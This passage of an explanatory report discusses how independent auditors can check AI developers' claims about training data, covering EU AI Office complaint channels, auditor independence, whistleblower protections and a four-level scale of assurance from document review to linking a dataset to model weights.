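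Any person or company, including buyers, can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel for complaints about its documentation.

Independent auditors cannot force a developer to share its data. They need a regulator, platform or buyer to insist on an audit, or the developer to volunteer for one.

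### Independence and levels of assurance

The researchers in Dublin can grade a developer's summary without its permission, but they see only what it publishes. An auditor with access to private training data is usually invited and paid by the developer, and could lose the next contract by writing a harsh report.

Several arrangements would reduce this pressure. A regulator or platform could choose the auditor from an approved list, and the developer could pay a fee fixed in advance. The contract could let the auditor publish its report without the developer's approval. A second firm could also relabel some of the same images, and an auditor that expects this check has good reason to be careful. Relabelling 500 images would take one person less than an hour.

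*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, supports third-party evaluation as part of a "trust but verify" approach. It also recommends clear protections for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators, which would protect them from legal action over good-faith testing.

Whistleblowers are particularly useful for checking claims about training data. An auditor might never learn of a training stage that the developer left out of its records, but an employee who worked on it would know. Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has a reporting tool for whistleblowers.

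The word "audited" can describe very different amounts of work. Financial auditors distinguish between limited assurance, where they make a few checks and report that they found no sign of an error, and reasonable assurance, where they gather enough evidence to say the accounts are right. A similar scale for claims about training data could have four levels.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a good result supports |
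|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads the developer's published and internal documents | The documents are complete and don't contradict each other |
| Process check | Reads the filtering code and reruns it on part of the crawl | The filter works as the developer describes |
| Content check | Draws random samples and has people label them | The counts are right for the dataset the auditor saw |
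| Link to the weights | Also checks the fingerprint and tests the training records | The developer trained the model on that dataset, apart from small additions |

The Dublin grades come from a document review that used only public documents. Lantern-VL's audit was a content check, which is enough for a buyer who wants to know how well the filter worked and will trust the developer about which data it used. A buyer who won't trust the developer on that needs the fourth level and has to ask for it before training begins.
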